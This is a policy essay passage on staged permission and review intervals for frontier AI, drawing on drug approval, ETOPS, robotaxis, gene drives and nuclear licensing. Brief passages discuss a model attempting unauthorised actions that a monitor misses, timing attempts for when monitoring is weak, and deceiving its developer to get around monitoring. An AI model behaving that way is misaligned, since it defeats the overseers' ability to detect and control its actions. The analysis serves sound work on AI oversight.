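The best-known evidence against slow approval concerns a law that Congress passed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by insisting on better safety data. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

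In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He found little evidence that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the law harmed consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. When Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, they found that research productivity fell in both countries, but further in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused part of the fall. Peltzman may also have underestimated the waste that the law prevented. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products that it had approved before 1962 on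 safety evidence alone, it judged about a third of them ineffective.

The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new drugs reached Britain years before the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". One example was practolol, a heart drug that Wardell thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could cause serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. When a country waits to approve a drug, patients may die without a good treatment, but the country also learns from harms elsewhere.

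In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the benefits are economic gains converted into years of life and the harms leave out drugs that stayed on sale. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects.

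Even with these reservations, the case for faster review is stronger than the case for accepting less evidence. Extra reviewers mainly shorten the wait for a decision after trials are complete, though deadlines can have side effects. Accelerated approval saves time by releasing a drug before its main trial is finished. An AI regulator could likewise save time by hiring more evaluators before it considered dropping any tests.

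### What carries over to AI

Evaluators could easily apply the rule of dosing one person first to tests of AI agents. In a test like AISI's of Claude Mythos 5, they could complete one run and read the full record before starting a few more. They could also set a rule that any contact with an outside system stops the test. This would usually add hours or days. Evaluators could also copy EMA's rule that makes it easier for researchers to extend a review than to shorten it.

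AI developers can collect some kinds of evidence much faster than drug companies can. The RotaTeq trial took four years, whereas a popular chatbot can reach 70,000 people in minutes. A developer can also give a new model to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who still have the old one. But the RotaTeq researchers knew which harm they were looking for, could confirm it with a scan, and followed more than 99.9% of the infants. Chatbot developers often do not know who their users are or what happens to them after a conversation. Many of the harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, have no agreed definition, and some affect people who never used it.

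Drugs also stay the same after approval. EMA expects the material in the main animal studies to be representative of what volunteers receive, and a company that changed the active molecule would have to start again. An AI developer could in principle meet this standard more exactly than a drug company, because copies of a model's weights are identical, but developers frequently retrain their models, change their instructions and connect them to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes require new tests. Otherwise, the trial results would soon no longer apply to the product in use.

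One patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, so a drug trial can estimate a stable rate of harm. With AI, the rate of harm can jump when attackers share a way round a safeguard. A medicines regulator can also stop shipments and recall unused stock, which is impossible once an AI model's weights have been published.

The FDA's gates work mainly because a company cannot legally sell a new drug without the agency's approval. Developers of frontier models mostly face no such veto. Despite its veto, the FDA approved Exondys 51 on weak evidence and took 30 months to remove Makena. A weaker AI regulator would probably find it harder than the FDA did to withdraw a popular product. It would do better to set the terms before a model's release, requiring that the follow-up study already be under way and that permission lapse if the developer does not deliver the results on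 time.

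## What staged permission has shown for aircraft, driverless cars and modified organisms

Drug regulators mostly decide whether a company may sell a product. With long-distance flights, driverless cars and genetically modified organisms, regulators also decide where and on what scale people may use the product, and they widen the permission as evidence accumulates. This approach has worked very well for airliners. Driverless cars have had one serious reversal in California, and a mosquito project in Burkina Faso ended within days of a release that the authorities had approved.

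### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if an engine stops over the ocean, the crew has to reach an airport before the other fails. A US rule from the age of piston engines therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable. The FAA (2003) recounts that in 1985 it began to allow exceptions under a closely monitored programme called ETOPS, short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. The limit soon rose to 120 minutes, and in 1988 to 180. Defense Daily reported that the Boeing 777 later gained approval for 207 minutes in some cases.

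Approval depends on the record of a particular combination of aircraft and engine. The FAA's *Appendix K*, part of its certification rules, normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world's fleet. It also limits the 12-month average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. After approval, the fleet must keep its shutdown rate within a limit that is stricter for longer distances, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reprints.

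| Permitted flying time from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Estimated chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 120 minutes, once airlines have made the required changes | 0.02 | 1 in 600 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 400 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes (here 330) | 0.01 | 1 in 900 million |

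The last column is a rough estimate that assumes engines fail independently. If *r* is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is 2*r*. If the nearest airport is *T* hours away, the chance that the other stops on the way there is *rT*, so the chance of losing both is 2*r*²*T*. Because *r* is squared, a fleet that halves its shutdown rate can fly four times as far from an airport at the same estimated risk. At the longest distances, the estimate comes close to the FAA's usual limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure.

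Nobody could check a rate of 1 in 900 million directly, since that would take about 2.7 billion flight-hours without a double failure. But single shutdowns are common enough to count. A fleet exactly at the limit of 0.05 would have 12 or 13 of them in its first 250,000 engine-hours. Defense Daily put the fleet's actual rate at about 0.01, or one shutdown in every 6,200 eight-hour flights, which was about half the 0.02 limit for 180 minutes at the time.

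No ETOPS flight has had a fatal accident caused by both engines failing for unrelated reasons. But the assumption that engines fail independently does not always hold. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic after mechanics fitted a mismatched part to one engine. The crew did not recognise the leak and sent fuel from the other side to the leaking side, until both engines ran out of fuel and stopped. The crew glided the plane to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. ETOPS rules try to prevent such shared causes of failure, for instance by discouraging airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

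Extensive testing can replace some of the flying hours needed for approval. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute ETOPS flights from its first day of service, after Boeing had tested the engines and other systems much more heavily than usual. *Appendix K* still lets the FAA accept fewer hours if a manufacturer has compensating evidence, such as experience with another aircraft. But by 1995 regulators had learned which faults to test for from ten years of ETOPS flights, and AI evaluators do not yet have a comparable record.

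As engines improved, other dangers became relatively more important. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) deals with cargo fires, loss of cabin pressure and running out of fuel, none of which an extra engine prevents. The original rule had treated the number of engines as a proxy for safety. Since 2007, passenger aircraft with three or four engines have also had to meet special requirements when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport, as the FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) explains.

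### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing a driverless car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it for the public. A robotaxi service also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no cap on their fleets. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) says the city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before it authorised expansion.

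On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The car had not detected her underneath it, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits to Submitting a False Report to Influence a Federal Investigation*.

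Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had decided not to explain what it showed.

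The missing footage mattered more than the crash statistics, which would show only one more collision, started by a human driver. The footage revealed that the car's usual response to a collision could make an injury worse, a general flaw that a regulator would have missed if it had received only monthly totals.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for driverless testing. It suspended the public service on two separate grounds, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force meanwhile, and the company had to show that it had corrected the problems before the DMV would lift it. CBS News reported that Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV had therefore moved the company back to the first stage, but only after Cruise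 had carried passengers for three weeks following the crash.

Cruise later admitted that it had also given federal investigators a false report. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it in a competitive market.

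### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Regulators can count crashes as easily as engine shutdowns, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to be compared with human drivers at 95% confidence. For the bottom row, the test must also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
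|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event, to show that the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the cars are 20% safer, if they are | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 46 days, but that would put thousands of cars not yet shown to be safe on public roads. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations and other tests, pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise at scheduled reviews as evidence came in.

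Companies have since driven far enough to answer some of these questions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its public driverless service started in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It now operates in other cities too, including Atlanta.

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. These comparisons exclude freeways and count every crash regardless of fault. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and adjusts it for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Other researchers can check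 the results because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the crash reports it used.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and counts only crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

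The IIHS result varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes over a longer period and against a different human benchmark. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong, but the size of the improvement depends on how researchers measure it.

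Neither comparison shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference. The total it needs depends on how much safer the cars are. If they reduced deaths by 80%, about as much as they seem to reduce injuries, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing an improvement over Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers. That is roughly twice what Waymo has driven. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles.

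The results also apply only to Waymo. Over the same four years, the IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. Federal rules required companies to report crashes but not mileage. The researchers also had to read hundreds of crash descriptions to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

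### California's new rules of 2026

In April 2026 California changed its rules to fill some of these gaps. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two test phases before moving on. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

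The mileage requirement can screen out only cars that crash far more often than human drivers. A car that crashed at the human rate in the IIHS study would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash, and one that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence, and the DMV needs staff who can judge it.

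California's new rules allow driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds but require them to complete 500,000 miles in each phase. A heavier vehicle does more damage in a crash, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California had previously barred these trucks altogether, while the technology advanced in states such as Texas.

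The DMV can now also limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. After an incident it could, for example, keep the cars off the road in heavy rain instead of choosing between a warning and a suspension. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The rules do not change the utilities commission's separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so two agencies still share responsibility for robotaxis.

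### Modified crops and mosquitoes

The European Union wrote staged permission into its 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms. Under the directive's "step by step" principle, a developer gradually reduces containment and enlarges the release, taking each step only if the results of earlier steps indicate that the next is safe for people and the environment. A new crop typically moves from the laboratory and greenhouse to small field trials, then larger ones, before the developer applies to sell it. Permission to sell under the directive lasts at most ten years unless renewed.

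Staged permission has led to little cultivation of modified crops in the EU, where farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory. Field trials can provide evidence about risk, but many of these governments and their voters objected for other reasons.

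A gene drive is much harder to withdraw than a modified crop, which a farmer can stop planting and destroy in the field, although some pollen and seed may escape. Normally a parent passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive raises this share to nearly all of them, so the modification can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, or to make them unable to transmit it.

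Suppose 1 in 1,000 copies of a gene in a mosquito population carries a perfect gene drive that does not harm its carriers. If the mosquitoes mate at random, the share of copies without the drive after *n* generations is 0.999 raised to the power 2ⁿ. The drive would reach about 64% of copies after 10 generations and 98% after 12. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 0.1%. Real gene drives spread less perfectly, and mosquitoes may evolve resistance, but a drive from a small release could still spread widely without anyone deciding to move to the next stage.

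The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on modified mosquitoes sets out four phases. Researchers start in laboratories and cages, continue with small, isolated field trials, and then run larger trials that measure the effect on disease. If a government adopts the method, monitoring continues during routine use. For a self-sustaining gene drive, the first open release is the hardest decision to reverse, even though it may be the smallest release.

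The research group Target Malaria added intermediate steps by starting with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified males in Burkina Faso. The country has over 12 million malaria cases and close to 30,000 deaths a year, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. Males of the next strain were fertile and produced almost only sons. This strain also had no gene drive to boost the inheritance of the change, so researchers expected it to disappear from the wild.

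Target Malaria obtained approval from the national biosafety and environmental agencies in July 2025, and also had clearance from an ethics committee and the agreement of the communities at the field sites. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 of these males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. On 22 August the military-led government announced that it had halted all the work, which had begun in 2012, and ordered the remaining samples destroyed (The North Africa Post, *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row*).

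The government cited a lack of public support. Kupferschmidt describes a disinformation campaign before the raid, but APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reported that a local coalition that monitors biotechnology had also openly opposed the release. The halt came too soon after the release to have been based on its results. The project's caution did have one benefit, because the modification in the released males was not designed to spread, and sealing a laboratory would not have stopped a working gene drive.

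### What made the steps credible

Engine shutdowns were a good basis for ETOPS because they are frequent enough to count and closely connected to the disaster regulators want to prevent. AI regulators would need a similar warning event. One candidate is a model's attempt to do something without permission, which succeeds only if the monitoring system misses it. If a model makes such an attempt once in 10,000 tasks and monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100, an unauthorised action would succeed once in a million tasks. Demonstrating a rate that low directly would take about 3 million tasks with no successful unauthorised action. But 100,000 tasks would produce about ten attempts, and 1,000 faults planted to test the monitoring would produce about ten misses, which is enough for a rough estimate of each rate.

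The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A model that can tell when monitoring is weak might make its attempts only then, which would make the estimate much too low. Similarly, the ETOPS arithmetic does not account for a leak that drains the fuel for both engines.

A count also depends on honest reporting. An airline would struggle to hide an engine shutdown, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers usually know about it. The Cruise footage was on the company's own systems, and the DMV learned what had happened only because another agency told it. AI developers similarly hold the logs of what their models do. Embedded evaluators would give a regulator a second source of information. California treats misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspension, which gives companies a reason to disclose bad news early.

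California could withdraw Cruise's permission quickly, partly because few people depended on the service. Its passengers could take another taxi, whereas patients who feared losing a treatment pressed the FDA to keep drugs available. An AI regulator would therefore find it easiest to withdraw permission while a release was small, before customers had built their businesses around the model. The order also made Cruise responsible for showing that it had fixed the problem, so delay did not help the company. None of this would help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because such a model, like a gene drive, can keep spreading after its developer stops releasing it.

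Public consent has been the least predictable condition. Pedestrians do not choose to share a street with robotaxis the way passengers choose to board an aircraft. Good safety data did not settle the dispute over robotaxis in San Francisco. After Waymo cars killed animals there, a member of the city's governing board urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. In Burkina Faso, the people nearest the release of modified organisms had agreed to it, but the national government still stopped it. A frontier AI model can affect people in every country where it is available, and no existing body can consent on behalf of them all.

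## How often to reassess

An AI company may replace its best model within a year of an assessment, while an airliner changes little in the year after it passes its tests. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November. Any staged permission for AI therefore needs rules for when the next assessment is due and what happens if it isn't finished on time.

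### Dates, progress and incidents

The simplest trigger for a new assessment is a fixed date. Everyone knows when the review is due, so assessors can hire staff and outsiders can prepare questions. But the date doesn't change with the pace of the technology, and a company can release a much stronger model the week after a review.

A progress trigger requires a new assessment after a set increase in computing power or measured ability. Three leading companies' first safety frameworks based this trigger on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold trigger requires a review about every seven months. If growth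 speeds up to 100-fold a year, the same rule requires a review about every three and a half months.

Developers can also improve a model with little extra computing power by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore planned to test for such improvements about every three months as well.

A trigger based on measured ability is awkward because someone has to test the model to find out whether it is due for testing. Assessors can use quick, cheap tests to decide when to run slow, thorough ones, but only if the quick tests can still distinguish between models. In METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows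 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse on tasks that require judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A trigger based only on coding and mathematics could therefore overstate progress in other areas.

An incident or other event can reveal a danger that scheduled reviews weren't designed to find. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

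The reporting deadline runs only from discovery. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January 2026 test incident, so even a strict 15-day rule would not have produced a prompt report. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, counting a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt. Catching problems before they become incidents requires date and progress triggers, and the safest rule is to reassess at whichever trigger comes first.

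### How much changes between reviews

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months and reviews come every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews. According to Newsroom America, it doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 8 between yearly reviews. If it doubles every two months, it grows by a factor of 64.

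A regulator can also choose how much growth it will tolerate between reviews and calculate the interval from that. If it will tolerate at most a fourfold increase, it must review every two doublings, which means every eight months when *d* is 4 months and every four months when *d* is 2 months.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If it fell steadily from four months to two over a year, there would be about 4.2 doublings that year, and the time horizon would grow 18-fold. A regulator who had chosen a yearly review expecting 8-fold growth would have underestimated it by more than a factor of two.

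An eightfold increase in task length does not imply an eightfold increase in danger, or even in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters little for setting a review interval, which depends only on the doubling time, but it is a problem for setting a threshold such as "models that can do a month of work".

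Even a 10% error in the estimated doubling time matters when reviews are far apart. If the estimate is about two months, actual growth could be anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold to 3.2-fold over three months.

A more serious objection is that benchmarks give the wrong doubling time for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A regulator worried about AI running whole research projects might therefore be able to review less often than METR's chart suggests. For cyberattacks,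 where success is easy to check, the benchmark pace is probably the better guide.

### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the doubling time has shortened comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

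Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

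If the same speed-up applied to time horizons that had been doubling every four months, they would grow far more between yearly reviews than before.

| Speed-up | Growth between yearly reviews | Interval that would keep growth to a factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8-fold | 12 months |
| 1.3 times | 15-fold | 9 months |
| 2 times | 64-fold | 6 months |
| 3 times | 512-fold | 4 months |

The possible growth in a year varies greatly across METR's range, but the review interval needed to contain it varies only from four to nine months. A regulator can therefore choose a sensible interval without knowing the exact speed-up.

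Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they must be arriving two to three times as fast to account for the acceleration. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it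 is roughly right, further improvements in AI could shorten the doubling time again before the next yearly review.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Released models give a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is visible in the unreleased models, so a progress trigger that relied on public releases would probably have gone off late. Epoch AI, a research group, had already found that progress sped up on several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not show the same speed-up.

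### The intervals in current rules

Anthropic's safety policy now schedules reassessment mainly by date. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In 2026 it published one in February and another in August. It changes the policy itself more often. Anthropic (2026) lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July.

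SB 53 places the most duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For models in internal use, large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". Developers choose that schedule themselves, so the three-month interval is more of a default than a strict limit.

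The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has several triggers for reassessment. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission considers once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It has to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

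| Review | Interval | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | 3 months, unless the company sets another schedule | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | 1.7 to 2.8 | 2.8 to 8 |
| Model reports under the EU code | 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| SB 53 framework review | 1 year | 8 | 64 |
| AI Act's lists of high-risk and banned uses | 1 year | 8 | 64 |
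| AI Act as a whole | 4 years | 4,096 | About 17 million |

The bottom row shows that a four-year evaluation can assess whether a law has worked but is too slow to keep up with changes in the models. The row is not a forecast, since few exponential trends last that long.

The table also leaves out the time it takes to write and check a report. Anthropic's August report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. With reports six months apart and the same delay each time, the latest independent review could be almost ten months out of date before the next one appeared. That is enough time for growth by a factor of about 5 if the doubling time is four months, or almost 30 if it is two months.

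Shorter intervals help only if the reports are good. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI) welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. A company that had to write a full report every month might repeat the last one, so monthly tests and a thorough report twice a year would probably reveal more.

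### Reviews that follow the political calendar

Governments usually schedule reviews around budgets, legislative sessions and annual reports. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed. Another state department must advise each year whether the state's legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology.

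These dates make it easier for people outside the industry to take part. Campaign groups and journalists can prepare for a report they know is coming, and a legislature can respond by increasing evaluators' funding, which it normally does only in a budget. Reports that come out on the same day each year are also easier to compare. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Using the evidence this way depends on lawmakers reading it when they can act on it.

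The drawback is that recommendations can take a long time to become law. If California's first recommendations arrive by 1 January 2027, a legislator could introduce a bill that winter and the governor could sign it in the autumn. It would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the models would be at least a year newer than those the recommendations covered. In Texas, where the legislature holds a regular session only every other year, the wait could be twice as long.

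Monetary policy shows one way to combine the two speeds. The British government confirms the Bank of England's inflation target at least once a year, and a committee of the Bank sets interest rates eight times a year. The committee can also hold extra meetings, as it did twice in March 2020 when the pandemic began. For AI, a legislature could likewise revisit its limit on risk once a year, while an expert body checked models against it every few months and after every serious incident. This works only if the expert body can act on what it finds, because otherwise it would have to wait for the legislature to act.

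### Sunset clauses and missed reviews

The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether it applies to a permission or a restriction. If nobody renews a permission, the activity has to stop, whereas an activity becomes legal again when a restriction on it lapses, as happened in 2004 when the US Congress let its ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire.

A sunset clause on an AI restriction protects developers from a rule that no longer serves its purpose, such as a compute threshold that now covers harmless models, while one on a permission protects the public from a model that nobody has examined recently. A law could contain both, but anyone who wanted to weaken it would then only need to block renewal of the restrictions.

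Some sunset clauses allow automatic renewal. The AI Act gives the Commission a five-year power to amend parts of the law, which is extended for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Legislators are busy and rarely object, so clauses like this usually extend existing arrangements.

Under SB 53, permission to use a model does not expire. A developer that misses a summary may be fined but can keep using the model. Stopping a widely used model over a late report could harm hospitals or businesses that depend on it. A less disruptive default would be to freeze the model's permission at its current level. Existing customers could keep using it, but the developer could not add users, connect new tools or use the model to train a successor until the review was complete. A freeze would not remove an existing danger, so evidence of serious harm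 should still lead to a full stop.

### Ten-year reviews of nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators rely on long intervals between reviews. Under EU law, the operator of a nuclear plant must reassess the plant's safety at least every ten years, looking at ageing, experience elsewhere and developments in international standards. French reactor licences have no fixed end date, so these reviews are the main occasion for deciding whether an old reactor may keep running and what improvements it needs. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest operating reactors beyond 40 years.

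A ten-year review interval suits a nuclear reactor because its design changes little and steel ages slowly. Inspectors also visit between reviews, and the operator needs approval for important modifications. When the Fukushima accident in 2011 exposed a danger from extreme floods and long power cuts, European regulators ordered special tests of every plant without waiting for the next scheduled reviews, and finished the main round in about a year. AI regulators could likewise combine regular reviews, supervision in between and an immediate response to accidents, but with far shorter intervals.

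The United States licenses nuclear reactors for 40 years, and the licences are renewable. If an operator applies at least five years before its licence expires, the old licence stays in force until the regulator decides. The licence for one reactor at Indian Point, near New York, was due to expire in 2013. The regulator didn't renew it until 2018, but the reactor could keep running in the meantime. The rule protects operators from the regulator's delays, but it removes the pressure on the regulator to decide.

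### Pesticides and the cost of a backlog

Pesticide regulators have had much more trouble keeping to their schedules. In 1972 the US Congress ordered a re-examination of older pesticides. Progress was so slow that in 1988 Congress set a timetable for finishing in the late 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency finished in 2008. The next round requires reviews every 15 years. Its first deadline was October 2022, but Congress moved it to October 2026 when the agency could not meet it. In general, companies may keep selling a pesticide while its review is late.

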